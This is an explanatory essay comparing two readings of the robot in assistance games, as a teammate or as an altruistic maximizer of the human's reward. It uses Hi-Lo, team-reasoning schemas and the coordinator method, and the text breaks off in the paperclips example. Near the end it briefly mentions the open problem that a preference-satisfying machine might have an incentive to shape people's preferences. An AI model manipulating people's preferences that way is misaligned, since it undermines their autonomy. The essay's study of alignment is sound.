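# Assistance games and team reasoning: is the robot a teammate or a maximizer of the human's reward?

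## Background: assistance games, common payoffs and team reasoning

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together when only the person knows the goal. The players are the human and the robot, which can be any AI agent. Both receive the human's reward as their payoff, but the robot has to infer that reward from the human's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, often called CIRL, as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an autonomous system pursue what people want when they are prone to misstate it.

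Team reasoning is a theory from economics and philosophy that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed separately, starting in the 1990s. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part in it. A robot in an assistance game seems to fit both this description and that of an individual who maximizes somebody else's reward.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe a human and a robot preparing a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and she cannot tell it, an assumption meant to mimic the trouble people have in specifying what they want. At every step, each of them prepares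 one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they end up with the meal she wanted, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose she starts with a tomato. A sandwich needs none, so the robot can conclude that she wants soup. It might then predict that she will add the second tomato, and add bread because that would be most useful if she does. Or it might work out the best way for the two of them to make soup, and add bread because that is its part of the plan. Both ways of reasoning lead to the same action here, but they can lead to different actions when several plans are available or when the robot is unsure about its partner, and possibly when she wants to switch it off.

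### Games, payoffs and best responses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as a situation in which at least one agent can do best only by anticipating how others will respond. The agents are called players. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do, whatever the others do. A payoff is a number that represents how highly a player ranks an outcome. Many economists use payoffs to represent only what an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about, which need not be pleasure or money, so a firm, a bee or a robot can have payoffs. When the outcome is uncertain, a player maximizes her expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

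A player's best response is a strategy that maximizes her expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

Assistance games are common-payoff games, in which every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. The best combination of strategies in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium, because no player can raise the common payoff above its maximum by departing from it. But a common-payoff game can also have equilibria that are worse for everyone than some other equilibrium, and this causes most of the difficulty discussed below.

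### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these elements:

- a set of world states $\mathcal{S}$, which both players observe;
- a set of actions for the human, $\mathcal{A}^H$, and another for the robot, $\mathcal{A}^R$;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of each next state after the two actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
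- a probability distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over the initial state and the parameter;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human observes $\theta$ and the robot does not, but both know $P_0$. At each step, both see the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$ and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. In the kitchen, $\theta$ is the recipe she has in mind. It can also be a quantity. In the same paper's office-supplies example, $\theta$ is the relative weight she puts on paperclips and staples.

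A joint policy is a pair of rules $(\pi^H, \pi^R)$. Hers may depend on $\theta$ and on everything that has happened so far; the robot's may depend only on what has happened. The value of the pair is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$. The expectation is over the possible goals as well as chance events, because whoever chooses the pair in advance does not know what $\theta$ will be.

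Under this definition, the robot has a fixed objective, to bring about reward for the human, and it gets better at this as it learns what she likes. It does not adopt her desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. A robot that inferred her reward function and adopted it would want coffee for itself. Because both players' rewards in the assistance game come from the same function, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone having to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

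Finding the best joint policy does not settle how the robot should act. That policy represents what the human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$, and one can compute it as if a single planner controlled both. But engineers program only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish finding the optimal joint policy from "solving" the game, because a real robot also has to deal with uncertainty about what its partner will do.

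Later versions change the order of play. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at every step and the robot sees her move before it chooses. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use the same order over many rounds and let $\theta$ change between rounds. They stress that coordination is a fundamental challenge even though the players' interests never conflict.

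### The Hi-Lo puzzle

The simplest game that isolates this challenge is Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without seeing the other's choice. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, uses these payoffs, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither player has private information, and neither can gain at the other's expense. Nearly everyone sees at once that both should choose high, and in one experiment that Gold reports, 54 of 56 subjects chose high. But (low, low) is also a Nash equilibrium. If Player 2 chooses low, Player 1 gets 1 from low and 0 from high.

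Suppose both players are rational, meaning that each maximizes expected payoff given their beliefs, and that this is common knowledge: each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Player 1 should choose high if she expects Player 2 to choose high. She should expect that only if he has a reason to choose high, and he has one only if he expects her to choose high. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle. Either expectation, high or low, would be self-fulfilling if both players held it, but the assumption of rationality gives them no reason to hold either.

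Gold and Colman go through several attempts to break the circle. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them. The axiom gives the right answer by stipulating it, and Harsanyi later abandoned it. Another proposal is that players choose (high, high) because it stands out. It does stand out, but that gives me a reason to do my part only if I expect you to do yours.

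A more tempting argument for choosing high contradicts its own assumption. It assumes that Player 1 has no idea what Player 2 will do, so she assigns probability ½ to each of his choices. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and low an expected payoff of ½, so she chooses high. But Player 2 can follow this argument too, so he would foresee her choice and choose high with certainty, not with the probability of ½ that she assumed.

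Altruism does not give players a reason to choose high in Hi-Lo either. Let each player $i$ maximize $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j$, where $x_i$ is her own payoff, $x_j$ is the other player's, and $\lambda$ runs from 1 (complete egoism) to 0 (complete altruism). In Hi-Lo $x_i = x_j$ in every cell, so the sum equals $x_i$ for every $\lambda$ and the payoff matrix does not change. In an assistance game with these payoffs, a robot that cares only about the human's payoff therefore has no more reason to choose high than an egoist would.

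### Individual reasoning and team reasoning as schemas

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, locate the trouble in the question each player asks. They write out patterns of practical reasoning as premises and a conclusion, in the way a logic textbook writes out an argument. Individual reasoning, in its simplest form, runs as follows:

1. I must choose left or right.
2. If I choose left, the result is $O_1$.
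3. If I choose right, the result is $O_2$.
4. I want $O_1$ more than I want $O_2$.

Conclusion: I should choose left.

In a game, the second and third premises depend on what the other player does, so the reasoner has to add a forecast of that player's choice. "I am Player 1 in Hi-Lo, and Player 2 will choose high with probability 0.5, so I should choose high" is valid reasoning. But common knowledge of the payoffs and rationality does not provide 0.5 or any other probability.

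Simple team reasoning, from the standpoint of one member of a group $S$, has different premises:

1. I am a member of $S$.
2. Every member of $S$ identifies with $S$, and this is common knowledge in $S$.
3. Every member of $S$ wants the value of $U$ to be as large as possible, and this too is common knowledge in $S$.
4. It is common knowledge in $S$ that one combination of actions, $A$, gives a higher value of $U$ than any other.

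Conclusion: I should choose my component of $A$.

Gold and Sugden define identifying with a group as conceiving of it as a unit of agency that acts as a single entity in pursuit of a single objective. $U$ measures how far the group attains that objective. In Hi-Lo the two players' payoffs are always equal, so it is natural to let $U$ be the common payoff. Then (high, high) is the unique best combination, and each player concludes that she should choose high. She reaches this conclusion without first predicting what the other player will do, but she can then be confident that he will choose high too, because he reasons from the same premises.

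The schema yields no conclusion without the second premise, that each member identifies with the group. Gold and Sugden do not argue that rationality requires people to identify with any group. Bacharach thought identification depended on how a person psychologically frames her situation, and in Sugden's theory people may or may not choose to reason this way, depending partly on whether they have assurance about the others. The premise is demanding for a human and a robot. Both would have to see the pair as a unit, and each would have to know that the other does, so programming the robot to see it that way would not be enough. The fourth premise matters too, because the schema yields no conclusion if two combinations tie for best.

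Ordinary individual reasoning is the special case of the schema in which the group has only one member. In larger groups, the two differ in who counts as the agent. Gold and Sugden use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that changing the payoffs cannot substitute for changing the agent. Two players get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect; if only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If every payoff is replaced by the average of the two players' payoffs, both players pursue the same objective, and each gets 8 from mutual cooperation, 6 from mutual defection and 5 from a mismatch. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and the players face a variant of Hi-Lo.

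An assistance game also gives two players a single payoff function, but by Gold and Sugden's argument, this alone does not make them a single agent.

Gold uses "reasoning" in a loose sense that doesn't require conscious thought. The schemas describe a system's goal and the logic behind its output, without specifying the process that produces that output. Some game theorists would drop the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "team-centred choice" for those who want to model, without a theory of rationality, how people's choices depend on the groups they belong to. On either usage, one can ask which schema fits a robot's choices without supposing that the robot thinks of itself as part of a "we".

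### Two readings of the robot

On the individual reading, the robot is a single agent that maximizes the human's reward by choosing its best response to what she will do. On the team reading, the robot belongs to a team with the human, and it works out the best plan for the two of them and does its part. The distinction has a precedent in work on people. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) relate Bacharach's theory to Raimo Tuomela's contrast between reasoning in the "I-mode" and in the "we-mode". Applying the distinction to the robot in an assistance game brings together two literatures that have developed largely separately.

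The vocabulary of robotics papers is weak evidence for either reading. Malik and colleagues write that the human and the robot are "on the same team", meaning that they collaborate to achieve the same goal. Lazarski and Fisac call a joint policy a "team strategy" and say the two players are like a "hive mind" when the robot also knows $\theta$. These phrases describe a shared reward and joint optimization, and don't assume that the players identify as a group. The 2016 paper doesn't cite Bacharach, Sugden or Gold. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use "team decision theory" to mean a tradition in control theory, dating back to Roy Radner in 1962, that studies optimal cooperation.

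What the payoff represents would be better evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that attempts to maximize the human's reward, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes one that aims to maximize the human's utility. An altruist would be described the same way, and on the orthodox view, which Gold and Sugden oppose, an altruist still acts as an individual on her own preferences. On the team reading, the payoff would have to be the pair's objective. The numbers are the same on both readings, so the reward function alone cannot settle which is right. But $\theta$ describes only what the human wants, which counts somewhat in favour of the individual reading.

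The way the robot computes its choice is a second source of evidence, and it is easier to inspect. An individual reasoner needs a model of the human's behaviour and returns a best response to it. A team reasoner searches over pairs of policies and takes its own half of the best pair. Some published methods have features of both. Lazarski and Fisac define a solution as the pair that maximizes $J$, but for a certain class of games they find it through a chain of best responses to hypothetical players. The resulting behaviour often won't distinguish the methods either, because each half of the best joint policy is a best response to the other half.

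The readings differ most clearly in what the robot does when several plans are possible and it has no information about which one the human will follow. Hi-Lo itself turns out to be a poor test. A robot that simply assumed the human was tossing a coin would choose high, and so would a team reasoner. A less symmetrical game does better. Take these invented payoffs, each of which both players receive:

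| | Human: A | Human: B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: A | 10 | 0 |
| Robot: B | 8 | 9 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, and (A, A) is the better one. A robot that expects the human to choose by coin toss gets 5 on average from A and 8.5 from B, so it chooses B. A best-responding robot chooses A only if it thinks the probability that the human will choose A is above 9/11, about 82 per cent. A robot that reasons by the team schema chooses A without that forecast, provided that the premises about common knowledge hold. If it learned that the human was about to choose B, those premises would be in doubt, and simple team reasoning would no longer determine its choice. It also wouldn't determine a choice if plans tied for best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the problem of multiple optimal pairs in a footnote and leave it to future work.

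Tests of this kind also depend on the order of moves. In the 2016 definition, both players select an action at each step before seeing the other's, so a game like Hi-Lo can arise inside an assistance game even when the robot knows the goal. If the human moves first and the robot watches, that game disappears, because she chooses high and the robot's best response is high. A choice between codes can remain, however. In the kitchen, bread and meat are both useful for either meal. Before the tomatoes are available, she could start with bread to indicate a sandwich and meat to indicate soup, or the other way round. The robot sees which one she picks up but not which code she is using. If one code led to a slightly quicker meal, choosing between them would again be a Hi-Lo game.

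## Whose goal the shared payoff represents

Both players in an assistance game receive the same payoff, but researchers describe it in two ways, sometimes in the same paper. Lazarski and Fisac write that the human and the robot take turns acting "to achieve the human's objective", and then define $R$ as "the shared reward function". The mathematics is the same either way, but the phrases suggest different answers about whether the robot pursues the human's goal or one that belongs to the pair.

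In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", rather than a goal of its own just like the human's. In their example, an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can learn from someone's mornings that she wants coffee, but they don't want the robot to want coffee too.

Let $c_H$ be 1 if the human has coffee and 0 otherwise, and let $c_R$ be the same for the robot. A robot that copied the human's desire for coffee would try to make $c_R$ equal 1, whereas in the assistance game both players' payoffs depend on $c_H$. But a team can also aim to get one of its members a coffee, so the example fits both the individual and the team reading. Its wording suggests the individual reading, because it mentions an objective for the robot but not for the pair.

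### An altruist is still an individual

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors, built a general proposal for AI on this idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates its three principles, which in paraphrase are:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
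3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) had already called the first of these a principle of altruism, and he means it strictly. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics include a separate duty for a robot to protect its own existence. Russell calls that duty unnecessary in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, since a machine should keep itself in working order only because people benefit from it. He argues from the same principle that a well-designed machine would sometimes decline to tie people's shoelaces, as a parent does once a child is old enough, because people don't want to lose their own abilities.

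This description fits the individual reading well because, as Gold and Sugden stress, an altruist's preferences are still her own. A robot of Russell's kind could reason without using the word "we": "I want her to be as well off as possible, this action will achieve that, so I should do it."

The individual reading requires only that the robot have an objective that governs its choices, and Russell's robot has one. Russell does write that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, which might seem to rule this out. But an agent's "own objective" can also mean one that serves its interests, and the robot has no objective of that kind.

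In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, Gold (2014) calls such agents "benefactors". Each has taken on the team's payoff function but still reasons as an individual. She cites Bacharach's proof that a team's best decision rules are always Nash equilibria among benefactors, but that benefactors can have other equilibria too. So a robot could have the right payoff and still face the Hi-Lo problem of which equilibrium to expect.

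### What a team may aim at

The team reading works only if a team could have the human's reward as its objective, and on Bacharach's theory it could. He expected that group objectives would usually be fair, and that a group would prefer any outcome that was better for some members and worse for none. But according to Gold, he offered these as hypotheses to test and built neither into the concept of a group goal. He even thought that group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause. If a team can have an objective that some members die for, it can have one that consists entirely of what one member wants. A mountaineer's support crew might be such a team.

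Gold and Sugden suppose that people who identify with a group want to promote the combined interests of its members. Russell holds that the robot has no interests. If both are right, the combined interests of the human and the robot are just the human's interests, and the team's payoff function $U$ is again her reward function. This is an inference from combining the two views, but it removes the most obvious objection to the team reading, that $\theta$ describes only one of the two players.

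Sugden's theory is more restrictive. He wants to explain how people cooperate for mutual advantage, so in his account a team pursues outcomes that benefit all its members, and team reasoning should leave nobody worse off. The sum of the members' payoffs can't measure mutual advantage, because one person's large gain can outweigh another's loss. Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas propose a measure in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (2018). Roughly, they put each player's gains on a common scale and score an outcome by the smallest gain.

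When both players always receive the same payoff, the smallest gain rises and falls with that payoff, so the measure selects the same outcome as ordinary maximization. This argument is conclusive only if the robot's payoff measures an advantage to the robot, and in game theory a player's payoff doesn't have to measure that.

Sugden's condition can be stated as requiring either that no member ends up worse off or that every member gains. If the robot has no interests, nothing can make it worse or better off, so the first version holds trivially for the robot and the second fails. Sugden's theory is about people, for whom the difference hardly matters, and it doesn't clearly settle which version applies to such a robot.

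In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, raises the possibility that designers could make machines with subjective experience extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences, which he calls "kind of a win-win". Such a robot would itself gain, so the design would satisfy both versions of the condition. Russell answers that even this doesn't seem right, since nobody would want a human being to be drugged into happiness as a permanent servant. His worry is about freedom, which a measure of each party's gains won't capture if the payoffs leave it out.

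The team reading is therefore possible on Bacharach's view of group goals but doubtful on Sugden's. Even on Bacharach's view, the fact that a team could have this objective doesn't make the robot a member of one.

### Private goals and group reasons

Tuomela's distinction between the I-mode and the we-mode can help clarify what membership would add. A person in the "pro-group I-mode" adopts the group's goal as a private goal and works for it because she wants it achieved. In the we-mode, she acts as a member, because the group has this goal. Tuomela's collectivity condition adds that a we-mode goal is satisfied for one member if and only if it is satisfied for all of them. If two hikers each privately want to reach the summit, one can succeed while the other fails, but if their goal as a pair is that the pair reaches it, neither has achieved that goal until both are there.

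The two players in the kitchen example succeed or fail together, so the assistance game appears to meet the condition. They do so because the designer gave them the same reward function, whereas Tuomela requires the condition to hold because the members have collectively accepted the goal as theirs. The players would still succeed or fail together if the robot privately wanted her to have her soup, so equal payoffs are compatible with both modes.

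Who controls the goal is more revealing. Partners in a joint project usually can't replace its goal without consulting each other. But when the human's preference changes between rounds, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow, the robot's payoff changes at once, without the robot's agreement and whether or not it has noticed. This doesn't refute the team reading, since a group could adopt the rule "our goal is whatever she currently wants". But it does make the robot look more like someone who has taken up another person's goal than someone who helped set a common one.

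Hakli and colleagues argue that the we-mode does not reduce to the I-mode, and they take Bacharach's mathematical results as support. If they are right, a robot that privately pursues the team's goal is a different kind of reasoner from a team member, and we cannot tell from the payoff alone which kind a given robot is.

### The robot as employee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare the game to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, chooses incentives so that an agent, such as an employee, will act in the principal's interest. The formal definition of the assistance game labels the players "human or principal" and "robot or agent". The second label can mislead, because an "agent" in AI is anything that perceives and acts, and as Russell notes, the term doesn't imply acting on somebody's behalf.

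The comparison is useful mainly for showing how robots differ from employees. Employees have desires of their own, so an employer who rewards the wrong thing gets the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Steven Kerr's 1975 article on this, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". They argue that misalignment with a robot comes entirely from the difference in information, because if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. This assumes that programming or training reliably installs the objective that the engineers wrote down. Russell adds that because people build the robot to benefit themselves, the appropriate way to define a solution of the game may differ from the usual one in economics.

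Economists' principal-agent models include wages, bonuses and monitoring because the two parties want different things. In an assistance game, the human and the robot share an objective, but they know different things and have to coordinate, as members of a team do. The principal-agent comparison therefore supports the individual reading on whose goal the payoff represents, but much less on what kind of problem the robot has to solve.

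### Several people with different goals

The two readings are easier to separate when the robot serves more than one person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give each of $N$ people a private reward function $R_h$. The robot maximizes an aggregate of them,

$$R^* = W(R_1, \dots, R_N),$$

where $W$ might be the sum of the rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. Each person still tries to maximize her own $R_h$. The payoffs are no longer common, and the game is no longer fully cooperative.

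In one version, people first demonstrate what they want, and the robot then acts on what it infers. Each person's total payoff is a weighted average of what she gets during her own demonstration, with weight $\alpha$, and what she gets from the robot's later behaviour, with weight $1-\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, the demonstration matters to her mostly for its effect on the robot, and she may do better by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues adapt Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting to show how general this problem is. They call a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. For small enough $\alpha$, a procedure without randomness is straightforward only if the robot has just two possible courses of action or one person dictates the result.

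They also tested this in a simulated five-by-six grid with three features that people could value. The robot inferred a single reward function from two people's pooled demonstrations. The second person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which the second did not value, a solver found a misleading demonstration that served the second person better. In it, the second person aimed for a path that would offset the first person's when the robot averaged the two.

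Giving people real rewards while they demonstrate partly remedies this, because anyone who pretends to like something has to put up with it for a while. Fickinger and colleagues study a setting in which people take turns operating the robot and choosing among options, each of which gives them an immediate reward. These rewards reduce the share of cases in which people gain from manipulation. Fickinger and colleagues use this effect to construct a procedure that is approximately efficient and gives people a reason to reveal their preferences.

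The individual reading extends to all this unchanged. The robot is an altruist towards several people and maximizes $R^*$ given what they do. The team reading conflicts with Gold and Sugden's schema, which requires every member to want to maximize the same $U$. Here the people want different things, and only the robot wants $R^*$. Bacharach considered teams in which some members are known not to reason as members, and the others do their best for the group given how those members will behave. But if the robot is the only one who reasons as a member, doing its best for the group means maximizing $R^*$ given what everyone else does, which is the same as the individual reading.

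If the people identified with the group, each would want $R^*$ maximized and would have no reason to mislead the robot. Exaggerated demonstrations are therefore evidence about how the people reason, but they don't show how the robot reasons.

The choice of $W$ also affects whether people have reason to join the team. Suppose two people would get 2 each without the robot. With the robot, one plan gives them 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. A robot that maximizes the sum picks the first plan, which leaves the second person worse off than she would be without the robot. On Sugden's account, she then has no reason to join the team. A robot that maximizes the smaller payoff picks the second plan, from which both people gain.

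The usual theoretical argument for a sum comes from another of Harsanyi's results, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticizes. Suppose that everyone, including the AI system, maximizes expected utility, that all the people have the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever all the people do. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem is sound, but its first assumption is that each person has a utility function.

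### Whether people have a reward function to share

That assumption is also necessary with one person. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes or makes them exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human preferences are incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one country would make her prefer it, but she may well remain undecided.

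They also object that the usual kind of reward function adds up rewards from separate moments, so it can't express the value of keeping a promise unless the description of each moment records that somebody made one. They add that preferences change as people learn and reflect, or decide to live differently, and that many preferences are about other people, such as a parent's concern for a child, whereas AI researchers often treat preferences as concerned only with a person's own good.

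Researchers often let preferences stand in for values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read and coded 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences. They collected the papers by following citations to four influential works, mostly on training language models with human feedback, so the result applies more to the wider field than to research on assistance games.

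Assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one, a distinction Spizzirri (2026) draws in *The Specification Trap*. In the formal definition, every $\theta$ in $\Theta$ yields a complete reward function. The possibility that she has none therefore starts with probability zero, and no behaviour of hers can raise it.

How much this matters depends on what the robot is for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function in narrow settings where people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. They object to using one for assistants that help with a person's life as a whole. The kitchen game, with its two possible meals, is one of the narrow settings.

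*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the assistance game but relaxes the assumption that the human's preferences are complete. If a robot forces her to choose between options she can't compare, she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. A robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality, so the paper proposes letting the robot represent the two options as incomparable.

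Spizzirri thinks such methods only postpone the problem, because the system eventually has to act. It must then weigh the values against each other, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human, which he says does not scale. This last objection seems overstated. Asking about every decision would be unworkable, but most decisions aren't hard in this way, and a person facing the emigration choice would presumably want to make it herself.

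Changing preferences are harder to accommodate. For their main results, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Their model can therefore handle a person whose tastes drift, but their guarantees don't extend to someone whose tastes the assistant has shaped. Russell lists such influence among the open problems, since a machine meant to satisfy preferences might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

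Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would admit that some choices are hard and leave them to the person. It would respect her values even when they conflict with her immediate requests, and it might refuse to help her harm others.

On this proposal, the robot's standard of success comes from a role that a wider group has defined, rather than from one person's reward or an agreement between the human and the robot. Acting well because the role requires it is closer to Tuomela's we-mode than to Russell's altruism. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind mutual benefit among people with different values, and the robot's role is part of what those people agree about.

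## How the best joint plan is computed

The payoffs fit both readings, so the way the robot's behaviour is calculated may be better evidence of which is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best joint policy by replacing the human and the robot with one imaginary planner, who works out a rule for each of them. This looks like team reasoning, but an individualist can answer that the planner is only a shortcut to finding two policies that are best responses to each other.

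### An imaginary coordinator

An assistance game is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a problem in which several decision-makers share a reward but have different information. General methods for solving Dec-POMDPs take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, because each decision-maker has to allow for the others' actions, which depend on information it lacks.

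With only one decision-maker, the problem is an ordinary POMDP. The decision-maker may not see the full state of the world, but it can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and update it after every observation. Ordinary POMDPs are still hard to solve, but much easier than decentralized ones.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) showed in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* how to turn many decentralized problems into ordinary POMDPs. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the decision-makers share. The coordinator gives each decision-maker a "prescription", a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information they might have.

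In the smallest example, two controllers each see one shared signal and one private signal, then choose between two actions. Every signal has two possible values. A controller's strategy must name an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the shared signal first, so it only needs to give each controller a rule that maps the private signal to an action. Each controller has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal. The coordinator therefore evaluates 32 pairs instead of 256 and finds an equally good plan.

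Assistance games suit this method because $\theta$ is the only private information, and only the human has it. The coordinator's problem goes as follows:

1. The coordinator sees the world state $s$ and both players' past actions, but not $\theta$. It has a belief $b$ about $\theta$, which starts from the prior $P_0$.
2. It chooses a rule $\delta: \Theta \to \mathcal{A}^H$ for the human and an action $a^R$ for the robot. The robot has no private information, so it needs only an action.
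3. The human applies the rule to the $\theta$ she knows, and both players act.
4. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every $\theta$ for which $\delta$ prescribed a different one. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator chooses again.

In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example of such a choice, the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the robot prepares bread in either case. If she then prepares tomatoes, the coordinator's probability for soup becomes 1.

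The best choice at each step satisfies

$$V(s,b)=\max_{\delta,\,a^R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta)+\gamma V(s',b')\big],$$

where $s'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief. The second term gives the coordinator a reason to have the human teach. A rule that makes her actions more informative can be worth choosing even if it lowers the immediate reward, because a more accurate belief leads to better choices later.

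The hidden state in this problem is a pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|\mathcal{S}|\cdot|\Theta|$ possible hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each player's history of private observations, and the number of such histories grows exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every joint policy in the assistance game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

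They also prove that some optimal joint policy depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. This is because the coordinator sees exactly what the robot sees, so they have the same belief. If two different histories leave the same food on the counter and the same probability of soup, the best plan can treat them alike. The human's part of the plan depends on the robot's belief as well as on $\theta$, so she has to keep track of what the robot believes.

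### The coordinator and the team reasoner

One version of Gold and Sugden's schema for team reasoning is written from the group's viewpoint and ends "each of us should choose her component". To explain how several people could reason as a group, they imagine an open meeting where someone announces each premise, everyone acknowledges it, and the group then draws the conclusion. The coordinator resembles the chair of this meeting, but can do the reasoning without the others present.

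| Team-reasoning schema | Coordinator's calculation |
|---|---|
| We are the members of the group | The human and the robot are the two players |
| Each of us identifies with the group | No counterpart |
| Each of us wants $U$ to be as large as possible | The coordinator maximizes the expected common reward |
| One combination, $A$, is better than any other | The coordinator finds a best pair of rules, which may tie with others |
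| Each of us should do her part of $A$ | Each player applies the rule it receives |

The coordinator and the schema both rank whole combinations, not one player's options, and both derive each player's part from the best combination. The coordinator ranks rules where the schema ranks actions, but this difference matters little because a rule just specifies what to do under each possible $\theta$.

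The main difference is in the second row. The decision-makers in Nayyar and colleagues' construction are "passive" and use the prescriptions they receive. They don't need to think of themselves as a group, or know that anyone else does. For the same reason, the construction doesn't need the premises about common knowledge. A team reasoner does her part because she can count on the others to reason as she does, but the coordinator can rely on the decision-makers because they are defined to follow its prescriptions.

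### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by hand. The human acts in a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in a deployment phase. She can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Before she acts, the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

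The plan is easiest to compute starting with the robot. The reward is linear in $\theta$, so the robot can act as if $\theta$ equaled its mean $m$ under the robot's belief. The robot's options are worth $90(1-m)$, $50$ and $90m$, so it should make 90 staples if $m$ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if $m$ is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

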